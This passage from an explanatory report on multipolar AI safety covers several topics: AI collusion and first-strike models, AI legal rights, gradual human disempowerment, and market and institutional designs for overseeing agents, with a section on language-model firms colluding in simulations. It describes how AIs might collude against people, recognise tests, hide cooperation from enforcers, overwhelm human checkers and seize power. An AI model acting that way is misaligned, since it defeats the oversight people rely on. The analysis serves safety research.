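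Rewards should therefore work best for misconduct that is hard to find but easy to confirm. An AI that reports a rival's secret way into a computer network can prove it exists by using it to get in, but a claim that a rival's economic advice is subtly self-serving has no simple test.

### Bargains that leave people out

A common objection is that AIs much smarter than people would find a way around this arrangement. If twenty of them could all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, it seems rash to assume they would fail to cooperate just because people had set them up as rivals.

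*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) argues that AIs will probably cooperate more with one another than with humans, because they will have better tools for cooperation than people have. The American constitution sets politicians against one another, but this works only because their ability to collude is limited. A group of AIs could have excellent checks and balances among themselves and still treat humans as an unchecked government would. The author expects an outcome between this and real protection for people, but can't tell which it will be closer to.

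One such tool would be the ability to read another program's code. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, welcomes this in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* because AI assistants that could verify how others would respond to an offer might keep agreements that people would be afraid to make. This could help their owners escape social dilemmas. But AIs plotting together could use the same ability to check that none of them would inform on the others, which would remove the distrust that made a small reward effective.

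AIs that seized power together would still have to share what they took. Suppose two AIs each get 5 units of resources under human control and could seize 100 together. An even split would leave both much better off. But if one AI will soon be strong enough to destroy the other, the weaker AI has little reason to trust a promise to share and may be safer reporting the plot. The same commitment problem can drive states to war.

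Fears of AI war and fears of AI collusion rest on partly opposite assumptions. If AIs can easily make binding agreements, they are less likely to fight one another but more able to unite against people. If such agreements are hard to make, collusion is less of a threat, but people may get caught in fighting between AIs.

### Who can strike first

Brin wants AIs of roughly equal strength, but one AI might disable the others before they could defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between an attack and a defence. The first powerful AI starts to prepare an attack as soon as it can. A second AI reaches the same stage some time later and starts to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds, and the world becomes unipolar, if

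attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become powerful, so that time cancels out.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, so it is ready on day 18. A 6-day attack would succeed before then, but a 30-day attack would not. Amodei says American AI companies are a few months apart. In this model, a lead of that length would be decisive if an attack took only days.

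Equal strength does not guarantee that AIs would keep one another in check either. If preparing an attack takes less time than preparing a defence, the attack succeeds even when neither side lags behind the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely for cyberattacks. When both sides have few resources, the attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to find and repair that same flaw. The advantage may pass to the defender once it has the resources to find nearly all the flaws.

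An AI that could win might still prefer peace. Suppose the leading AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the other AIs would retaliate or refuse to trade after a failed attack, so that failure was worth 0, it would gain only if the chance was above 60 per cent. More rivals would help deter an attack, since more could retaliate and the attacker would have to defeat them all.

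An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because someone else may already be preparing an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities. Their suggestion conflicts with reciprocal accountability, which requires AIs to watch one another closely. The AIs might be able to check each other's payments and access to data centres without learning much about each other's abilities, but the two kinds of information will often overlap.

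Another option is to limit computing power, which would slow both attack and defence but leave the lag unchanged. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, the lag is 51 days and a defence takes 50. The defender is ready on day 101, one day too late. If the limits make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready on day 126. Engineers could also give the defender a head start by fixing software flaws in advance.

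The model is very simple, with one round, no bargaining, and a defence that never fails once completed. It also assumes the defence starts from nothing, whereas banks, armies and AI companies already have security systems. Still, it shows a real weakness in Brin's proposal, because a court for AIs cannot work if an accused AI can destroy it before the trial.

### Making a plot harder to organise

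Diversity of design helps against both collusion and surprise attacks, because AIs with different training are less likely to make the same decision and a single software flaw is less likely to disable them all. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin also calls for a variety of designs competing in the open, and worries about the trading programs that Wall Street firms develop in secret. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a more varied group of AIs may be harder to align, because a method that works on one may not work on another.

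Information barriers can stop AIs that might collude from finding one another. An AI that checks bridge designs doesn't need to know who drew them, who else is checking them or what it decided last week. Drexler would limit the channels between AIs and use fixed models that treat each problem separately. These barriers suit systems that answer questions, but they are much harder to maintain for the agents many customers want, which remember past work, use the internet and cooperate on long projects.

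A plot is also easiest to stop while it has few members. A company could make recruitment risky by sending its AIs fake invitations. If half the invitations were traps, the chance of success in the original example would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, and joining would be worth −5 even without a reward. Investigators can also rerun a saved copy of an AI many times under slightly different conditions to see how its behaviour changes, which they can't do with a human suspect. But capable AIs may learn to recognise these tests, and an AI that has seen many fake plots may doubt that the rewards are real.

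With the much larger prize of 10,000, even a 1 per cent chance of success would make joining worthwhile (0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 50 = 50.5). These measures are therefore much more convincing against AIs with limited aims, or against plots to cheat on a particular task, than against AIs that want to control everything.

### One controller or many

The alternative is for one AI or organisation to control all powerful AI, which would leave no rivals to collude or attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, then with only one, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. With a large number, about a tenth should share human values, and people could form a coalition with them, as small countries do with larger ones. Even with only 20, there is an 88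 per cent chance that at least one shares human values, if their chances are independent.

The AIs' chances of being safe may not be independent. If all 20 developers use the same flawed training method, their AIs could all fail together, so having 20 would add little protection. Even if some AIs are friendly, they may not be enough. Suppose a much better method gives each AI an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe. The chance that all 20 are safe is then only 12 per cent. If a single hostile AI could do irreparable damage, a world with 20 AIs would be far more dangerous than a world with one. The argument for many AIs therefore depends on whether the friendly ones could contain the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs could also make a multipolar world the worse choice.

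*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a broader comparison between a multipolar world and one with a single controller. Duettmann acknowledges that a multipolar world could spread dangerous biological and cyber weapons, leave rivals stuck in social dilemmas and carry a constant risk that some AI will attempt a takeover. But she thinks people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single controller. It could impose its values permanently, even if much of the world rejected them. The struggle for power would move inside the organisation, where ruthless people may have an advantage. An accident, hack or blackmail at that one organisation could do enormous damage. Its own AI might also deceive it more easily, because fewer outsiders would be testing its systems.

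An attempt to gain sole control could also provoke a preventive attack. Duettmann adds that concentrated power has historically gone with totalitarianism and genocide, while divided power has been more resilient. The history is more mixed than this, since rivalry among Europe's great powers led to the First World War. But a single controller's mistakes could be unusually hard to correct. Many tyrannies have ended because the ruler died or lost to a rival, and a superintelligence might not die or have any rivals.

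*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even a superintelligence that cared only about its own wealth would not take everything. One reason is that a ruler who can tax everything people produce does better by leaving them enough to keep producing. Another is that, when jurisdictions compete, a ruler who takes too much may lose people to a neighbour. The second reason requires at least two rulers, so it favours a multipolar world, though only if the AIs still have some use for people.

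A world with many AIs would still need a referee. Brin imagines a light-handed "overmind" that would make and enforce the rules for AIs. But a referee strong enough to stop any AI from seizing power might be able to seize it too. Democracies reduce this danger by dividing authority among police, courts and legislatures. If AIs did much of the work in all three, each would need to use a different model, because a police force and a court running copies of the same model might not check each other at all.

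## Whether humans would share in a peace among AIs

AIs could keep one another in check without protecting people. An AI might avoid attacking other AIs because they could retaliate, or because it gained from dealing with them. People might one day be unable to do an AI much harm or good, and then neither reason would protect them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that people could make themselves worth keeping around by giving AIs some of the legal rights companies have. They have in mind AIs that are partly misaligned, can plan around what others will do, and are moderately powerful. People could not reliably control such AIs, but the AIs would still risk something by fighting. A weaker AI would pose little threat, and a much stronger one would have no reason to bargain.

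### Why each side would attack

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. Suppose an AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, and the company could replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company would gain by switching, and the police and courts would support its decision. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable people first, and people who foresee that move have a reason to act even sooner.

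In the table below, an attack by people includes shutting AIs down or retraining them, since either would stop the AIs from pursuing their goals. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing theirs. The table lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

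Humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

A law against deleting AIs could make them prefer obeying to fighting, but this would work only if exploiting them were very profitable. Suppose the law makes people treat obedient AIs somewhat better, so that exploited AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring them 1,000, and people prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone, which would bring 3,000. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave people with less than 3,000, so they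 would no longer prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. The AIs would also have good reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that only cost them money.

### What trade would change

Trade can benefit both people and AIs. An AI needs computers, which people own, and people might want a vaccine that the AI can design. Without a court to enforce the deal, whoever delivers first may get nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with a court, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, compared with 1 if no trade takes place.

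A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce many small contracts. The AIs would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them, so that nobody could make them work by threatening to destroy them.

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. The table then looks like this.

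| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, this is an assurance game, so peace still depends on trust. The more valuable the trade, the less trust each side needs. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, an AI should choose it only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that people will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights while AIs are still weak, because people would show they were serious by giving up labour they could have taken for free.

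The figure of 1,667 trades makes peace look safer than it is. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits, so its choice would depend on how much trade still lay ahead. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, saying it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the discounting is light. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so no number of trades can match the 5,000 from attacking. The same calculation applies if each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last.

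An AI that knew when people would stop being useful would have even less reason to keep cooperating with them until then. Trust could break down long before that date, as it can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know which round is the last. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful equilibrium requires trade with no fixed end.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each group could still benefit from the other, so they don't show what happens when one side has little left to offer.

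The case for rights also depends on conflict being almost certain without them. If it is, rights can hardly make conflict more likely, though they might make a later conflict worse by giving AIs time to gather resources. But Salib and Goldstein note that the situation without rights could already be an assurance game. In that case, people and AIs might keep the peace without these rights, and the extra power that rights gave AIs would be harder to justify.

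### What comparative advantage protects

Even if AIs become better than people at every job, people may still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they give up less by doing them than an AI would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers because it has better uses for the computing power the work would take.

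Gains from trade explain why an AI might prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but not why it would prefer trading to robbing them. Suppose trade with a person yields an AI 2 units a year, but the land and energy that sustain the person would yield 50 in the AI's hands. Seizing them would leave the AI 48 units a year better off, so trade alone does not protect the person. Seizure would be unattractive only if it made the AI lose more than 48 units a year in other ways.

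Whether an AI would trade with people or seize their resources depends on what it is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. But an AI short of specialised computer chips might prefer to pay people, because people don't need those chips to live. If the person's land and energy were worth only 1 to such an AI, it would do better to keep the 2 it earned from trade. This preference might not last, since the AI could eventually use the land and energy to make more chips.

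Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people can become more valuable to AIs as they become more capable, because the time it saves them has better uses. But a more capable AI can also make better use of the resources that keep people alive. If both values in the example doubled, trade would yield 4 and the resources 100, so the AI would do better by trading only if its losses from seizing the resources exceeded 96.

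People could try to raise that cost. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. This might do people fairly little harm, since most ordinary computing uses other chips. The system wouldn't have to be reliable. A 50 per cent chance of destroying chips worth 100 to the AI would have an expected cost of 50, which is just enough in the original example. But an accident or a false alarm could also set off the system. Salib and Goldstein would also stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, copying themselves freely, or buying weapons and political influence.

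A person who owns the land in the example could rent it to the AI for up to 50, which is far more than the person's labour is worth. Property could therefore protect people much better than work, as long as someone enforced their property rights. AIs would probably want courts to protect their own property, and it might be simplest to let the same courts protect everyone's. But a legal system can protect some people reliably without protecting everyone, as when courts in the American South enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property.

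### Losing influence without an attack

People might also become powerless without anyone attacking them or breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because others need their work and cooperation. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

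In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A café sells the coffee its customers want because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would do less to serve everyone else.

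Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI far more quickly than they can train a person, and they don't owe it a minimum wage. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the change. In a simplified, illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every job, so rising wages in the early years would be little reassurance.

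Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep many of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, show what can happen when this dependence weakens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and rich families, and have less need to listen to anyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police would need its citizens even less.

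Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their society lost out to others. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of a pattern passing from one AI to another through what people publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text used to train later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, could then slip into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting.

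Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy, perhaps because AI businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause. In one of them, companies buy software to help their managers, then let it replace the managers because automated companies can make deals faster. Automated companies in construction, materials, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that can keep going without anything from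 outside.

At first, people do well. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. But regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are still serving people. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

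Each step can look like ordinary business. Suppose a steelmaker can sell a load of steel to a hospital for 100 or to a robot factory for 110. It chooses the factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the steelmaker. All three make a profit, and none of them means to harm the hospital's patients. If people have less and less to spend, the hospital will be outbid more and more often.

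### Owners, voters and loyal AIs

The companies in Critch's story presumably have shareholders, who could tell them to stop. People who own AI companies could also live well without working. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 but makes labour worthless, so the owners get everything. If the government took a tenth of the owners' income and gave it to the former workers, the workers would have 100, up from 60.

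Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy through ownership or government payments, but worry that people would still lose control. A shareholder who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind competitors who let AI decide. The shareholder's property would also depend on courts and police, and a state that used AI for both would have less need to keep shareholders happy.

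Allowing AIs to own property could speed up this loss of control. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and all wealth earns 20 per cent a year. People spend half their earnings and reinvest the rest, while AIs reinvest everything. After 53 years, AIs own just over half of all wealth, although people are over 150 times as rich as they were at the start. The rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend to prevent an attack could therefore help AIs gain economic power peacefully. Their proposed limits on weapons and self-improvement would not stop an AI from outbidding people for land.

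A tax that took half of the AIs' earnings would keep their share of wealth at 1 per cent in this example. Whether voters could get and keep such a tax depends on political power. Retired people already receive large pensions without working, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that government payments give the government power over the people who rely on them, while the government no longer relies on those people's taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Norway is encouraging evidence that good institutions can survive sudden wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. No country has yet tested whether good institutions can survive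 when the state hardly needs its people.

Another hope is that people will have AIs that are loyal to them. Such an AI could explain a complicated law, warn its user about a bad deal or help voters organise, so people would not have to face a world of fast, complex AI businesses alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. A loyal AI might tell a manager to replace the staff because the company would otherwise fail, and another might tell a general to automate the army because a rival had done so. Loyalty alone would not solve these social dilemmas, but loyal AIs might make it easier for people to agree on a common rule and check that others were keeping it. Loyal AIs would be less help to people who could afford only a little computing power.

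A gradual process should also give people time to notice and respond, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because those who gain from automation can use their growing wealth to weaken the response. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their paper and others, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt this progress by leading voters to restrict AI while they still had the power to do so, or by leaving AI companies with too few customers to pay for the next advance. But people may put up with a slow loss of influence if each step brings cheaper goods and better services.

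Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. As a first step, they recommend measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by counting how many major company decisions AI makes. These figures would be most useful early on, while governments still depend on the people who would read them.

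## Markets and institutions designed for AI agents

In Critch's story of the production web, automated companies trade so fast that regulators can't follow them. Several researchers hope to avoid this by designing the markets in which AI agents hire, pay and check one another. They argue that with the right rules, a population of agents could be safe even if some members were not. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, from December 2025, is the most detailed plan of this kind.

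The plan starts from the hypothesis that AGI might arrive as a network of narrower agents that together can do everything a person can, even if no single agent could. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this patchwork AGI. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could plan the work, another find company filings, and others extract the figures and write code to analyse them. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because the best general model is expensive and a cheap specialist is often good enough.

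A patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone planning it, either slowly as agents gained skills or suddenly when someone introduced a better program for dividing work among them. No company would have tested the whole network, since none would have built it. Overseers would have to look for signs that one had emerged, such as groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone.

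Part of the evidence for this hypothesis is already out of date. According to the paper, most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but by May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving this fast, one of them may become generally capable before any network does. The proposed rules would still be useful, because powerful agents would have to deal with one another.

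### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* assumes that no safeguard is sufficient by itself, so it combines four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with one another | Identities, stakes, taxes on harm, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for every agent that enters | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch |
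| Monitoring and oversight | Find dangers that the rules did not anticipate | Human overseers, practice attacks, tools for tracing failures |
| Regulation | Connect the market to the law | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly |

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses a tenth of dangerous events and they fail independently, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If a shared weakness makes every layer miss the same events, such as a flaw in a model that the agents, monitors and judges all share, one in ten gets through.

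### One job from start to finish

Suppose a dental practice wants to move its patient records to new software. Its agent searches the market and finds a specialist agent called Porter.

Porter's identity is a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge. A central directory links Porter's key, and any agent Porter creates to help it, to the company that owns Porter. The practice's agent then checks Porter's reputation, which is its record on earlier jobs. Porter has registered for the role of moving data, so the market lets it read the old records and write the new ones but not, say, send payments.

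Because a leak of patient records would be serious, Porter also has to put up a stake before it can accept the job. The terms go into a smart contract, a program that holds the payment and releases it once the work meets certain conditions. This contract limits Porter's computing power and forbids it to copy the records elsewhere.

An ordinary program can count the records that arrive but can't detect whether Porter has put an allergy warning in the wrong place. An AI judge therefore examines the work, and the contract pays Porter only if the work passes. If an independent AI overseer finds that Porter acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the practice or to an insurance pool.

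The market logs activity throughout the job. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would leave a visible break. If records leak a month later, investigators can use the log to trace who handled them.

Circuit breakers deal with problems that develop too fast to investigate first. If Porter began sending thousands of requests a minute or creating new agents at an unusual rate, the market would slow it down or charge it more. In an emergency, the market would halt all non-essential activity until overseers understood the problem.

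Porter's owner would also carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for leaks will charge careless operators more, and it can refuse to cover an agent that lacks basic safeguards. If the market admits only insured agents, that refusal keeps the agent out.

### Charging for harm and paying for care

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes taxing harms that are too small and frequent for anyone to investigate. Its main example is a shared database that agents fill with repetitive or useless entries. Suppose an agent gains 1 by adding a near-copy of an existing entry, while each of 1,000 other agents loses 0.01 because searches become slower and less accurate, for a total loss of 10. A fee of 10 per entry would make the agent pay for this externality, so it would add only entries worth more than 10 to it.

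The market would set the fee automatically by comparing each new entry with the existing ones. It would charge a high fee for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for a new, verifiable one. However, similarity is a poor measure of harm. A second report of a gas leak may look redundant but be valuable as confirmation, and an agent could reword an old entry to make it look new. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that other uses of the tax would need their own ways to estimate the value of information.

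A different problem is that careful agents can be driven out of the market, because safety checks cost money and customers may not be able to see them. Suppose a careful agent costs 16 a job and a careless one costs 8, while customers value a careful job at 20 and a careless one at 10. If half the agents are careful and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most 15. The careful agents lose money at that price and leave, even though customers would have paid 18 for a job they knew was careful.

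A trustworthy safety certificate would let careful agents charge up to 20. If the certificate cost 3 a job, they would make a profit of 1. But a careless agent with the same certificate would make 9, compared with 2 without it, so it would gain much more from certification. Certification therefore works only if careless agents usually fail the test.

Something like this may have happened with website privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others.

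### How large a stake has to be

Suppose Porter could sell the patient records for 1,000 and the market would detect the theft a quarter of the time. As with a fine, what counts is the stake multiplied by the chance of detection, so the stake must be at least 4,000 to remove the profit. If the market detected only 5 per cent of thefts, the stake would have to be 20,000. (If the market could also recover the 1,000 from every thief it caught, stakes of 3,000 and 19,000 would be enough.)

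High stakes can exclude small honest operators and leave the market to a few big ones. A large company can easily leave 20,000 in an account, but two students with a good agent probably can't. If they borrow the money at 10 per cent interest, they owe 2,000 a year in interest before they have earned anything.

If the judge wrongly condemns 1 per cent of honest jobs, an honest agent also loses part of its stake on average. This makes honesty less attractive, so the stake has to rise again to keep theft unprofitable.

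| Thefts detected | Honest jobs wrongly condemned | Stake needed | Honest agent's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 4,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 1% | 4,167 | 42 |
| 5% | None | 20,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 1% | 25,000 | 250 |

An honest agent that makes 100 a job before penalties could cover the penalties in the second row but not those in the fourth. Better detection is therefore worth much more than a bigger stake. Insurance could also help small operators, who would pay a premium instead of a large deposit. But a fully insured owner loses little when its agent misbehaves, so the insurer would have to make the owner bear part of the loss.

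A stake also has to grow with the amount of work. If Porter served ten practices at once with a single stake of 4,000, it could steal a total of 10,000 from all ten and lose only the 4,000.

Stakes have an advantage over ordinary fines. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) points out that a person who threatens a punishment may later decide it isn't worth carrying out, whereas a smart contract takes the stake automatically. In its model, the offender can't work again until it has replaced the lost stake. Automatic enforcement ensures that a penalty follows a finding of misconduct, but the finding can still be wrong.

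### Why a good reputation can be tempting to spend

An agent that cheats also loses future business, so its reputation can partly replace a stake. But *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains that customers trust a reputable agent with more money, which gives it more to steal. If it can then easily start again under a new name, the prospect of losing its reputation may not deter it.

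A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. An agent earns a 5 per cent fee on a steady amount of business each month and values each month's income at 90 per cent of the previous month's, so staying honest is worth ten times its monthly fee. It can instead steal 60 per cent of one month's business, spend 200 on a new identity and start again with only 100 of business a month.

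An agent with 1,000 of business a month stays honest, because honesty is worth 500 to it and stealing is worth 445. If it earns enough trust to handle 3,000 a month, it cheats, because stealing is then worth 1,645 and honesty 1,500.

A stake equal to 20 per cent of its business would reduce the value of stealing to 1,045, if the agent always lost the stake when it stole. But an honest agent would have to keep 600 tied up all the time. Gatta and colleagues note that stakes make honest work more expensive, which can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

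### Separate powers and shared infrastructure

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (March 2026), Ruan objects that in existing systems the same agent often plans a job, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan proposes dividing these powers as a constitution does. One branch would set the terms of a job, another would do the work inside protected hardware, and a third would check the work before anyone releases the result or does something irreversible.

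In *AgentCity*, a follow-up from April, Ruan and Zhang (2026) have agents write the detailed rules as public code. One advantage is that people can read the code even when they can't follow an agent's reasoning. Ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes. Agents can't change the basic rules, such as the minimum stake. Every agent has a responsible human owner, who receives its rewards and penalties.

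Ruan and Zhang's central claim is less convincing. They argue that agents will together serve people well if every agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable. But Ana and Ben were reasonable owners with obedient assistants, and the restaurants still ended up mostly empty. Making owners responsible helps only if they pay for what their agents do to others.

There is also little evidence for the design. The March proposal is a working paper without peer review, and its only author works for the foundation behind the digital token the system would use for stakes. It illustrates the design with an imagined payment between countries. *AgentCity* proposes a much better test, an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share limited resources.

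Chan and colleagues would instead add tools to the internet that agents already use. They compare these tools to traffic lights, which make driving safer by changing the road rather than the driver. One group of tools would show who is responsible for an agent, as a number plate does for a car. Another would shape how agents deal with others, for example by giving them separate channels to a website. If a malicious program began spreading from agent to agent, the website could close those channels without cutting off its human users. A third would deal with harm afterwards, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions.

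This approach is the easiest to start with because some of the tools are useful even if few people adopt them. A company can benefit from rollbacks on its own, whereas an identity is useful only if others recognise it. But rollbacks can make owners careless, since they have less reason to prevent mistakes they can undo. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for access to rollbacks the way insurers charge for coverage.

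### What people have built and tested

The largest real system so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator controls them. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and defines separate registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues studied its use on three blockchains up to 13 May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

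| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that looked like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The feedback registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new account. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost about five US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The registry for independent checks, which is the closest thing to DeepMind's AI judge, was not yet running on any of the three.

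These results come from the first few months of a system that anyone could join without proving who they were. They suggest that reputation is of little use unless every agent is required to have a verified owner. They don't test the DeepMind plan, which has this requirement.

*AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer's agent might risk. Its own design relies on how much agents are willing to risk on one another, so creating many fake identities can't increase what honest agents will stake on them.

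Penalties have worked better in laboratory tests. *Institutional AI* proposes a public rule book that lists each penalty, what triggers it and how an offender can regain its position. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tests this in a simulated market where two companies run by language models repeatedly choose how much of several goods to produce. Left alone, the companies often divide the market between them.

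The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules and in 5.6 per cent of runs with enforced penalties. A written ban without penalties did not reliably reduce collusion. By contrast, written principles eliminated violations in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. The effect of an instruction may therefore depend on how much an agent gains by ignoring it.

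The experiment's market had only two companies, which made it easy to police. Because the experiment used public market results both to trigger penalties and to measure collusion, agents that learned to hide their cooperation from the enforcer might also have hidden it from the researchers. Monitoring a whole market outside the laboratory is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that tools for monitoring agents are still mainly confined to individual systems.

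### Useful agents have to reach outside

An agent that can't affect anything outside its market is safe but useless. The dental practice, for example, needs its records in real software. Any channel that lets an agent do useful work could also let it cause harm or escape, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the leakage problem. The paper proposes an enclosure with a few monitored openings, where people approve an agent's actions before those actions affect the real world.

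That approval could easily become a formality. If a market's agents take 10,000 such actions a day and each action takes a minute to check, checking them all would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would judge nearly 500 actions a day, and many would soon stop reading carefully. The paper acknowledges that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers.

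Rollbacks could reduce the burden of checking, because people would need to check in advance only actions that can't be undone. This would help with a mistaken payment but not with leaked patient records. The enclosure also has to contain the agents, which OpenAI's failed to do in July 2026, and that requires software without flaws that agents can exploit.

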